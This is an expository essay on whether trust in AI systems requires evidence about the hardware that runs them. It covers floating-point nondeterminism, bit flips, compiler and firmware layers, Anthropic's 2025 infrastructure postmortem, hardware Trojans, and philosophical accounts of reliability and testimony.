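# Hardware transparency and verification as a condition for trusting AI systems

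## How an AI model depends on the hardware that runs it

Hardware transparency is the availability of information about a chip's design, manufacture and operation to the people who rely on it. Hardware verification is the checking of particular claims about the chip, such as that it multiplies correctly or that nobody changed the circuit between the design and the finished part. Both matter to artificial intelligence because an AI model cannot run without hardware. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is stored as a file of billions of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a machine must combine those weights with a user's text through a very large number of multiplications and additions. That machine is usually an accelerator, a chip for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), Google's TPU or the neural processor in a phone.

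People disagree about whether anyone can be justified in trusting an AI system without evidence about the chips that run it. The answer depends in large part on how much the chips, and the software that drives them, can change what the user reads.

### From the weight file to the answer

Before a chatbot can answer questions, the company's servers copy the model's weights from disk into the memory of their accelerators, often splitting them across several chips because one can't hold them all. When someone types a question, a router sends it to one of these servers. The server computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

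The top layer of software on the server is a framework such as PyTorch or vLLM. It lays out the model's operations and, to save money, groups questions from different users into a batch. This grouping can change the answer because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a post by the company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The numbers computed for the same question can therefore be added in a different order depending on which other users' questions arrive at the same time. The resulting small differences carry through the model and occasionally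 change a token.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much a model's answers depend on the hardware set-up. They ran four models on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They always took the most probable token, to rule out chance. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and answers could differ in length by up to 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, the spread in accuracy on that test disappeared. Two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points even in bfloat16. Changing the set-up can change which word is most probable, and one different word early on changes the rest of the reasoning. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability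 of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

Below the framework, a compiler translates the program into instructions for a particular chip. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* describes two steps for the company's GPUs. The first translates code in a language such as C++ into PTX, an intermediate code not tied to a single chip model, and the second translates PTX into binary code for one family of GPUs. The developer can do the second step in advance; otherwise the driver, the software that operates the GPU, does it when the program runs. Updating the driver replaces its compiler and discards the translations stored by the old one, so an operator who has changed neither the model nor the application may be running different machine code afterward. NVIDIA presents this as a benefit because old programs pick up improvements, but it also makes it harder to establish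 exactly what code ran at a given time.

Errors in these layers can make a model's answers noticeably worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes problems that degraded Claude's answers for several weeks in August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for very long texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on TPU servers gave high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in the reply to an English question. The third problem came from the compiler, which was allowed to convert some operations on Claude's 16-bit probabilities to 32 bits. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token then disagreed, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. When engineers rewrote the code and removed an older workaround,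 they exposed another bug, in a fast approximate sorting routine that gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether this bug appeared also depended on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device, lies beneath the driver. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes a small processor inside the GPU that, by default on every generation since Turing, takes over initialization and management from the main computer. The firmware affects a model's answers indirectly, since the model's arithmetic happens elsewhere on the chip. But it controls how the chip starts and runs, so anyone able to alter it would control a layer beneath the driver and all the software above it.

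A model's output also depends on how the chip does arithmetic. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) studies the units that multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a language model's running time. These units do not follow IEEE 754, the general standard for this kind of arithmetic, because compliance would need expensive circuitry that AI work may not justify. Manufacturers seldom document what the units do instead, so researchers have to infer it by testing them with carefully chosen inputs. NVIDIA's V100 adds four products before it rounds, while its A100 adds eight. Tests collected in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) show that the V100, A100 and H100 keep their running sums to 24, 25 and 26 bits, respectively. Results from these three successive chips can therefore differ in the last digits even when all three are working correctly.

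The model's weights are stored in stacks of memory next to the processor, where a defect or disturbance can turn a stored 0 into a 1. Manufacturers add spare bits for an error-correcting code, which lets the system repair small errors. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RangeGuard* that current GPU memories have 2 spare bytes for every 32, whereas a realistic defect can corrupt 4 bytes in the same block. They cite Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times, or about every 18 hours. Those errors stopped the job, but silent data corruption produces a wrong result without any error signal, so the job continues.

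### Where the chip comes from

*Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (Speith, Speith et al., 2023) describes how a chip is made. Designers describe what the circuit should do in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. In synthesis, software turns that description into a plan of circuit elements, using a library that a large manufacturer typically supplies. The manufacturer, or foundry, receives the plan without its labels, comments and hierarchy and produces the physical chip. A system integrator then builds the chip into a server, a phone or a car.

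Different parties control these stages. The Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, notes that NVIDIA designs its accelerators and leaves manufacturing to foundries. Countries divide the work too. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) cites industry figures showing that the United States has 51% of the world's chip design and 68% of design software and licensed circuit designs, but 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging. The OECD finds that China, Taiwan, Korea, Japan and the United States hold nearly 90% of fabrication capacity, and that ten firms account for around half of production. These figures cover all chips, and the OECD warns that the distribution differs by type, so the shares for accelerators may differ.

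No party in this chain sees all of it. Even the designers don't fully know their own circuit, because synthesis software relies on rules of thumb and, for a complex design, produces a different plan on every run. Firms also hide their designs to protect their investment. The size of modern chips makes them harder still to inspect. Speith and colleagues mention an Apple processor with 114 billion transistors, and they estimate that only a few specialised companies and government agencies can physically inspect and verify modern chips.

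### Faults and tampering

*Reliability* is the degree to which hardware computes correctly when no one is attacking it. *Integrity* means not having been altered without authorization, and it applies to software, weights and data as well as chips. A worn-out memory chip can be unreliable even though its integrity is intact, while a chip with a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit, can work reliably for years until the Trojan is triggered.

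*Verifiability* is the possibility of checking a specific claim about hardware or a computation, with or without seeing the design. Transparency does not guarantee it, because the owner of a chip can learn little from an open design about whether the chip matches it. Verification does not require much transparency either. Khattak and Mikaitis checked detailed claims about units that NVIDIA barely documents. They built a software copy of each unit, compared it with real GPUs on ten million random inputs and corrected it until every bit agreed. The agreement is good evidence but far from an exhaustive check, since one small 8-bit operation has about 10^77 possible inputs.

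Hardware can produce errors by accident, through heat, wear, a manufacturing defect or a programmer's mistake, or because someone has deliberately tampered with it. An accidental fault and tampering can produce exactly the same wrong bit, but they call for different evidence. A long record of correct operation is a reason to expect few accidental faults, but it is only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the hardware, because a tamperer chooses where and when to interfere and may plan around the standard tests. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) notes that weaknesses from before manufacture can stay undetected into deployment.

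In their own case study, Hasan and colleagues simulated one module of an open-source NVIDIA accelerator design and sent it 31 requests. The module accepted all of them without checking whether the sender had the right to make them, and passed 30 on to other parts of the accelerator. This fits neither category neatly, because nothing had failed and there is no suggestion of sabotage. The module relies on the rest of the chip to keep untrusted senders away, and Hasan and colleagues say that whether this is a real vulnerability depends on the chip around it.

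### What one flipped bit does

A bfloat16 number consists of 16 bits: one for the sign (s), eight for an exponent (e) and seven for the fraction, or mantissa (m). With e and m read as whole numbers, the usual value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128).

To store 0.5, which is 2^(−1), the machine sets e to 126 and m to 0. Here is that number again after each of four single-bit errors:

| Bit that flips | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Value |
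|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 01111110 | 0000000 | 0.5 |
| top exponent bit | 0 | 11111110 | 0000000 | 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| sign bit | 1 | 01111110 | 0000000 | −0.5 |
| top mantissa bit | 0 | 01111110 | 1000000 | 0.75 |
| lowest mantissa bit | 0 | 01111110 | 0000001 | about 0.504 |

The exponent flip adds 128 to e and so multiplies the number by 2^128. The result is about half the largest value the format can hold. It dwarfs anything the chip adds to it, and doubling it overflows to infinity. Further arithmetic can then produce "not a number". Ko and colleagues show that a flip from 1 to 0 in the same position shrinks a value almost to nothing, which does far less harm. But every number smaller than 2 in size has a 0 there, so in a typical small weight that bit can only flip from 0 to 1, the more harmful direction.

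Experiments with artificial faults confirm the arithmetic. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports on bit flips injected into the matrix operations of a small language model during 1,000 training steps. Flips in the top three exponent bits made the evaluation return "not a number". Flips in the next two exponent bits visibly worsened the model, and flips in the sign or mantissa made no noticeable difference. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found a similar pattern for a trained model answering questions in float16, a format with a shorter exponent. On one test, a flip of the top exponent bit cut accuracy to about 63%, while flips in other bits left it between 80% and 93%.

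Flipping the lowest mantissa bit, by contrast, changes 0.5 by less than one percent, and healthy chips routinely produce discrepancies of that size. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough to raise the total to 1.0078. If 1.0 is added earlier, each small number is lost in rounding and the total stays at 1.0. The two totals differ only in the lowest mantissa bit, so someone who sees only the result cannot tell whether a bit flipped or the numbers were added in a different order. The cause usually doesn't matter, but the discrepancy could change which word the model picks when the probabilities of "have" and "know" are a hundredth of a percentage point apart.

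### Hashes, signatures and what happens after loading

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public procedure, called a hash function, computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit of the file gives a very different one. For a secure hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, so a hash can identify a file.

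A digital signature ties such a hash to a person or company. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed this file and that the file has not changed since, but it does not show whether the contents are any good.

Suppose a hospital downloads a model and finds that the hash of the weight file matches the publisher's signed value. The hospital can be practically certain that it has the right file on its disk. The server then copies the weights into accelerator memory and may convert them to another number format. The hash is computed only from the file, so it can't reveal changes to the copy. If a weight of 0.5 becomes 1.7 × 10^38 in memory, the file's hash still matches. It also still matches if a compiler error drops the most probable token. Anthropic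 attributes its 2025 problems solely to infrastructure bugs, so checking the hash of every weight file would not have helped its users.

The hospital could hash the weights a second time, in the accelerator's memory. That would catch the altered 0.5 if the change came before the check. It would not show what the multiplier then did with a correct 0.5, because the hash covers only the stored weights. The suspect machine also computes the hash, so an attacker who controls it can make it output whatever string the hospital expects. Attestation, a signed report from a device about its identity and the software and settings it started with, is meant to address this last problem.

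## The argument that trust in AI requires verified hardware

A hospital that has the correct weight file for an AI model still depends on the chip that runs the model. Some researchers conclude that nobody can properly trust an AI system without information about its hardware. The argument is short and each step looks hard to deny, but its conclusion could require anything from taking a chip apart to checking a calculation by hand.

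### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Relying on a system means acting as if it will work. A nurse who enters a patient's readings into a program because the hospital requires it relies on the program, whether or not she believes it works. Trust also involves belief. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief, so a doctor who trusts a cancer detector accepts its result as correct. Many philosophers hold that trusting a person also requires confidence in that person's goodwill, a moral element that Vandenburgh leaves out. Chips have no goodwill, but the question of goodwill does arise for the companies that make them.

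People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it and distrust one that does, so philosophers distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Speith and colleagues take their definition of trustworthiness from Kästner, Langer and others, who proposed it for software in 2021. A system is trustworthy to a person in a context if and only if

(a) the system works properly in that context, and

(b) the person would be justified in believing this if they came to believe it.

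A broken server fails (a) even if it has excellent certificates, and a flawless one fails (b) if the person has no good reason to think that it works. The words "would be" mean that nobody has to form the belief, so a hospital with sound test records can meet (b) before anyone reads them. Elsewhere in the paper, Speith and colleagues describe trustworthiness more briefly as correct functionality together with the ability to demonstrate it. That is a stricter condition, since a hospital might have good reasons to believe its server works and still be unable to prove it to a sceptic.

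The definition makes trustworthiness relative to a person. The same server can be trustworthy to the engineer who tested it but not to a patient who knows nothing about it. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif similarly argues that opacity depends on what a particular person already knows and needs to know.

More information does not always produce more trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found that many of them assumed that transparency builds trust, but the available experiments did not make clear when it does. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) relays one reason from Kästner and others: an explanation can reveal a problem that the user would otherwise have missed. A hospital that reads the error logs of its accelerators may trust them less, and that may be justified. The argument about hardware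 therefore concerns how much trust a person is justified in having.

### From the definition to the chip

Speith and colleagues reason from this definition to the need for hardware information. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system is trustworthy to a person only if it works properly and the person would be justified in believing so.
2. The system works properly only if its hardware does.
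3. Justified belief that the hardware works properly requires information about the hardware.
4. So the system is trustworthy to a person only if that person has information about its hardware.

There is a small gap between the premise about justified belief in the *system* and the premise about justified belief in the *hardware*. Closing it requires assuming that someone who is justified in believing that the system works, and who sees that it couldn't work on bad hardware, is also justified in believing that the hardware works. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle which belief comes first. Suppose an engineer gives a server a thousand problems whose answers she already knows, and it gets all of them right. She concludes that the system works, and from this she concludes that the hardware, which she hasn't looked at, worked too, at least on those problems.

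So what the conclusion requires depends on how the phrase "information about its hardware" is read. One reading requires someone to inspect the chip, for instance by comparing the finished circuit with its design. A weaker reading requires only indirect evidence about the chip, such as factory test results, failure statistics for the same model, a certificate or a signed report from the device. The weakest requires only evidence that the result is right, whatever the state of the chip.

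Some results can be checked without verifying the hardware that produced them. If a program reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers. The answer is correct even if the chip is faulty or an attacker has altered it. Cryptographers have extended this kind of check to much larger calculations with proofs of computation. A diagnosis from a chest X-ray has no such easy check, and the hospital may be using the program because no radiologist is free. The hospital then needs other evidence about the diagnosis, some of which may come from examining the chip.

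Under the definition, a system is trustworthy to a person only if that person has the evidence. If that person had to inspect the chip, almost no AI system would be trustworthy to anyone, because so few organisations can inspect a modern chip. Someone could accept this result, but the same standard would also rule out even the most thoroughly tested pacemakers, cars and telephones, so it would not help anyone choose between products.

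### Faulty hardware in a working system

A system can work properly on hardware that sometimes produces errors. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits, and others have effects too small to matter. A system of three computers that vote on each answer keeps working when one breaks.

Vandenburgh has a toy model that shows how an irrelevant influence can enter a calculation without doing any harm. The model has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an unrelated value y, which is 0 or 1 as well. It computes

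z = x + 0.3xy

and reports that x is 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, depending on y. The irrelevant value changes z, but every answer is correct. Vandenburgh is writing about models that use the wrong features, but a hardware fault that added 0.3 to the same sum would be just as harmless.

The premise should therefore require only that the hardware as a whole works well enough for the purpose. This version is very hard to deny, but it means users need more than a count of faults. Someone has to know whether the faults change answers that matter, which can be difficult to predict for a language model because its answers sometimes depend on tiny differences.

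Evidence about hardware can show that a machine carried out a model's calculations, but it leaves open whether the model deserves belief. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. They measured its accuracy at about 95%. Durán objects that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face, however well the network sorts the photographs. A perfect chip would still have reproduced the network's judgements, so verifying the hardware would not answer this objection.

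### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Reliabilism poses a more serious objection to the premise that justified belief about hardware requires information about it. On this theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't understand the process.

Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) applies the theory to computer simulations, under the name *computational reliabilism*. It starts from what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity, the problem that a simulation involves far more steps than a person could ever follow. If scientists had to check every step, they could never be justified in believing a simulation's results. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists are justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from Alvin Goldman,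 who developed the theory. If today's good espresso came from a reliable machine, and not by luck from a bad one, tomorrow's is more likely to be good too.

A history of successes and failures is only one of the four sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek describe. The second is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that the equations fit the world. The third is the expertise of people who choose the assumptions and recognise results outside the expected range. The fourth is robustness, or agreement between models built in different ways. For example, two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although one had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill. A hospital could apply the same idea to hardware by running a model on chips from two manufacturers. If the diagnoses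 agree, they are unlikely to result from a fault peculiar to one make of chip.

Computational reliabilism thus gives a good reason to reject compulsory inspection, but Durán and Formanek acknowledge that it still requires evidence. Under traditional reliabilism, a person can be justified in a belief without any reason to think that the process behind it is reliable. They find this inadequate for science, since it can't explain why scientists verify anything. Under computational reliabilism, a researcher may rely on a simulation without first justifying the method, but she must give reasons if she claims that a particular verification procedure is reliable.

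Someone who keeps to the traditional version can still reject the premise. On that view, a patient could be justified in believing that the hospital's server works without knowing anything about it, provided that whatever led her to this belief is in fact reliable. This position is consistent, but it gives the hospital little help in choosing between two servers, because the buyer needs reasons she can examine before she signs the contract.

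Durán and Formanek give an example of a program that is not opaque: a person who knows the processor's circuitry writes a few lines of machine code that print "hello world", and can justify every step. But this person knows the circuit's design, and if the foundry altered the circuit, the justification doesn't describe the actual chip. Durán's later account defines a reliable algorithm by how people specify, code and maintain it. However, evidence gathered on one machine applies to another only if the two compute the same way.

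Critics of computational reliabilism raise related worries. One of three challenges Alvarado (2024) lists in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* is that features inside an artefact may be indispensable to its reliability. Humphreys objects to judging reliability by the frequency of errors alone. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) explains Humphreys's objection with the example of a police face-recognition program that identifies many suspects correctly and then picks out the wrong person. One mistake hardly changes the error rate, but Humphreys thinks that a sufficiently serious one can be enough reason to stop calling the program reliable.

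Durán accepts that this is a real challenge, but replies that such errors happen when an indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing, so the remedy is better indicators. For simplicity, he treats a programmer's mistake and a flipped bit as the same kind of error, though he notes that the two need different methods. The difference is important for a hospital worried about its hardware, because a mathematical proof that the program is correct would rule out the programmer's mistake but leave the flipped bit as likely as before.

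### Three million clean runs

Statistics can show how much a good record is worth. Suppose a chip has the same probability p of giving a wrong result on every run, and that the runs are independent of one another. The probability of n correct runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, by the usual 95% standard, set this probability to 5%:

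(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean runs, the upper bound on the chip's failure rate is about 3%. After three million, it is about one in a million. If the failure rate were any higher than the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. The actual rate could be lower, or even zero. A single failure among the three million runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

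The table shows how likely three million clean runs would be for four different chips.

| How the chip fails | Chance of three million clean runs |
|---|---|
| at random, once in 100,000 runs | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| at random, once in a million runs | about 5% |
| at random, once in ten million runs | about 74% |
| only when it receives a trigger that the testers never present | 100% |

The last row shows the difficulty with hardware Trojans that wait for a trigger. A clean record is equally likely whether or not the Trojan is there, so it isn't evidence for either. Suppose that, before the tests, a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the chip has a fault that makes it fail at random about once in a million runs, and otherwise expects it to work. Three million clean runs should reduce that 1% to about 1 in 2,000. If the 1% were instead the chance of a hidden Trojan, the tests should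 leave it at 1%. Random inputs don't help much. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit pattern, three million random patterns have about a 1 in 6 trillion chance of including it.

Even without an attacker, a good record can mislead, because the calculation assumes that p stays the same, and p can change with temperature, age or the kind of work the chip does. An engineer who tested a single unaffected configuration three million times would have missed the sorting bug that Anthropic found in 2025. Durán describes a more expensive case, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance system used software that had worked properly on the Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and a number representing its horizontal velocity became too large for the 16 bits the software had set aside for it. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

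The record must also consist of runs that somebody checked. Years of hospital use without complaints don't count as a clean record, because a plausible wrong answer may never cause a complaint. A record pooled across many chips can also hide a bad one. If a thousand chips complete 3,000 clean runs each, the bound on their average failure rate is one in a million, but the bound for any individual chip is only one in a thousand.

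Vandenburgh's theory of knowledge offers a way to think about how much the possibility of a hidden trigger should worry an ordinary user. On this theory, a person knows something only if their belief couldn't easily have been wrong. Someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when the time happens to be 8:14 has a true belief but not knowledge, because a minute later the clock would have misled them. A visitor to a zoo can know that an animal is a zebra even though someone could have painted a mule, because the possibility of deception undermines knowledge only in places where deception is likely enough. Vandenburgh applies this to attacks on a model's inputs and concludes that what matters is whether the model is used somewhere such an attack is likely.

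By this standard, a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe can know that the answer is sound without ruling out a Trojan, but a defence ministry using an identical chip might have to rule one out first. A hospital can guard against attacks on a model's inputs by controlling who has access to them, but it can't control who has access to the circuit before it buys the chip, which is when an attacker would insert a Trojan. To be justified in thinking that such an attack is unlikely, the hospital needs to know something about who made the chip and who might have had a reason to tamper with it. This is also evidence about the hardware, although the hospital can get it without opening the chip.

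### Taking other people's word for it

Hardly anyone who uses a lift has examined the cable. Passengers trust that an inspector has, and that the building's owner would be in trouble otherwise. Most trust in technology works like this, and it seems reasonable. Experts do the same. Durán points out that people who build algorithms use modules that others have coded, instruments that others have calibrated and statistical methods that others have validated.

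Testimony is a good answer to the claim that users must study the chip themselves, but a much weaker answer to the claim that *someone* must have evidence about it. If a manufacturer tells a cloud company that its chips match their design, the cloud company tells a hospital, and the hospital tells a patient, the assurance has passed through three organisations but the patient has only one piece of evidence. She has none if the manufacturer never compared the chips with the design. This is a practical concern because each company in the supply chain can vouch only for its own part.

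Durán describes the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors exposed patients to radiation overdoses. Its developers had not tested the software thoroughly enough to catch critical bugs, its error messages were often cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to prevent a catastrophe. Patients had little choice but to trust the hospital, and the hospital had to trust the manufacturer, even though the testing was too poor to justify that trust.

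Institutions can make testimony more reliable by giving witnesses a stake in being accurate and by having someone independent check what they say. Vandenburgh notes that people can hold a human witness to account for what he says, but not an algorithm. In this respect, a manufacturer's statement about a chip is more reliable than a model's statement about a patient, because the manufacturer can lose customers or a lawsuit. Accountability works best for accidental faults, which the manufacturer also wants to avoid. It works less well if the manufacturer is itself the attacker, or if an employee or a government has tampered with the chips without management's knowledge.

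A certificate is also evidence only about what the certifier examined. Speith and colleagues mention separate standards for hardware safety and hardware security, so a safety certificate may not cover tampering.

### Who checks the checker

Every computer that checks another computer runs on its own hardware. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" how badly such checks can fail with a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into machine code.

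Thompson's attack has three steps. The attacker first changes the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that lets the attacker in. Because this change would be visible in the compiler's source code, the attacker also makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. Finally, the attacker compiles this version once and restores the original source code. Anyone who then reads the source code of either program will find nothing wrong, but the compiler in use still contains the attack and passes it on to every new version. Thompson warned that the same kind of attack would be even harder to find at lower levels, such as the microcode inside a processor.

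This problem is worst for compulsory inspection. An inspector who photographs a circuit and compares it with the design needs a computer to do the comparison. If she may trust only inspected chips, someone must have inspected the chips in that computer, using another computer, and so on without end. Computational reliabilism has the same regress. Durán and Formanek require the methods that establish a simulation's reliability to be reliable themselves, and they admit in a footnote that they can't say where the chain ends.

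One reply to the regress is that if knowledge required every verifier to be verified in turn, nobody would know anything about chips or anything else. A biologist can't prove that her eyes are reliable without using them or someone else's, yet she learns things by looking through a microscope. This is a fair point about knowledge in general, but it is less reassuring when an attacker may have tampered with the verifier, a risk the biologist doesn't face with her eyes.

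A more practical reply is to use checkers that are unlikely to fail together. Someone who suspects a compiler can build the same program with an unrelated one and investigate any difference in how the two versions behave. Thompson's attack would then go unnoticed only if both compilers contained it. If two checking computers each have a 1 in 100 chance of missing an error, and their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that they share a hidden flaw that makes both miss it, perhaps because the same foundry made their chips, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000, almost all of it from the shared flaw. Adding a third computer from the same foundry would make hardly any difference.

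The chain can also end in something simple enough to examine directly. A small checking device is much easier to inspect than an accelerator with billions of transistors, and a person can multiply 89 by 97 on paper without any device. Where no such check is available, engineers choose a component, called the root of trust, and assume that it works. Every later check on the machine depends on that assumption.

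## Hardware transparency and the explanation of a model

A hospital may have good reason to believe that the chips in its server work and still not know why the model on that server diagnosed a patient with flu. A specialist might be able to explain the model to the doctors, but she would be explaining the weights in the publisher's file, and the diagnosis came from a single run on the hospital's server. Her explanation accounts for the diagnosis only if the server carried out the model's calculation correctly in that run.

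### Three kinds of transparency

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of its algorithm, the rules it follows to turn input into output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

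Creel's example of a hardware problem comes from astronomy. Balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere to measure the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope's electronics and corrupt the data. The algorithm and code may be flawless, so studying them would not reveal the error. To find the flipped bits, scientists need to know about the hardware and the data it held during that flight. They also protect the measurements with circuits that resist cosmic rays and can detect and repair many of the flips.

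Run transparency includes the data because a sound program on a sound chip can still produce bad results if its input is bad. Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the estimate may depend on the number of earlier arrests. If the police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, the estimates reflect that bias, and nobody can see this from the algorithm or the code alone.

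According to Creel, having one form of transparency does not guarantee having another. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. The scientists knew which algorithm they wanted but not how the code carried it out. Conversely, an engineer can trace every number through a small neural network and still not know why it classifies one picture as a dog and another as a cat.

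This contradicts Paul Humphreys's suggestion that a person who could follow a program step by step would come to understand its algorithm. Creel's objection is convincing for large programs, where the difficulty is in how the steps combine. But the three forms are less independent in practice than her claim might suggest. To recognise a fault in a run, a person usually needs some idea of what the program was meant to do. A complete record of the telescope's memory, for example, is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the memory should contain.

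### What the weights explain about one answer

A toy model shows how an explanation can fail. Suppose a diagnostic program adds 0.5 for sneezing, 0.25 for a headache and −1 for fatigue, and reports flu if the total is above zero. In the server's memory, the top exponent bit of the sneezing weight has flipped, turning 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

| Patient's symptoms | Score from the weight file | Score on the machine | Diagnosis from the file | Diagnosis on the machine |
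|---|---|---|---|---|
| sneezing, headache, fatigue | −0.25 | 1.7 × 10^38 | not flu | flu |
| sneezing, headache | 0.75 | 1.7 × 10^38 | flu | flu |

When a specialist works through the file, her result for the patient with all three symptoms differs from the machine's, so she will notice that something went wrong. For the other patient, she gets the same correct diagnosis as the machine and has no reason for doubt. She will wrongly tell the doctor that the headache supplied a third of the score, when it made no difference on the machine because rounding removed the 0.25.

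The specialist could also study the system from outside. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, varies the details of a case, records how the answers change and fits a simple formula to them. In Creel's medical example, it gives a doctor a short list such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the grounds for diagnosing flu. If the specialist used LIME on the faulty server, she would find that only sneezing matters. Because this result describes the faulty server's behavior rather than the model's, the hospital might wrongly blame the model's training. If she used LIME on a healthy server, she would get a good description of the model but miss the fault.

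Creel counts LIME's list as a partial form of functional transparency because it describes how the model behaves near one case. It doesn't describe the code, the run or the whole model. Creel argues that explaining one path through a program isn't enough to explain the program. Otherwise, a hopelessly complicated system would count as transparent because somebody could follow the one path that leads straight to an error message. Understanding the whole model isn't always enough to explain a single run either, since the specialist in the toy example understood the whole model and was still wrong about one run.

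With a chatbot, the explanation of the weights stops even earlier, because the weights determine only how probable each possible next token is, and separate code then picks one. Claude, for example, uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and chooses among them at random. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" 97%, "Lyon" 1.5% and "Marseille" 1%. With a threshold of 0.99, all three stay in. If a bug then removes the most probable token, the code chooses between the other two in proportion to their probabilities and picks "Lyon" 60% of the time. Even a perfect explanation of why the weights favour "Paris" would not explain why the user read "Lyon".

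An explanation of a model's weights gives the reasons for an answer only if the machine carried out the calculation and picked the token as intended. A researcher who studies thousands of answers can usually assume it did, because a few bad runs will hardly affect her conclusions. But in a dispute over one patient's diagnosis, the parties may disagree about whether the machine worked as intended.

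### Correct weights, wrong answers

The degraded answers that Claude gave in August and September 2025 are a good test case, because Anthropic attributes them to its infrastructure and not to the weights. The three faults lay in different layers:

| Fault | Where it lay | Began | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| requests sent to servers set up for very long texts | routing | 5 August | new routing rules from 4 September |
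| Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | configuration of the TPU servers | 25 August | change reversed on 2 September |
| most probable token missing | compiler, exposed by new code for picking tokens | 25 or 26 August | change reversed from 4 September, then a new sorting method |

Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. The company received complaints from early August but could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but the engineers did not immediately connect the increase to the change.

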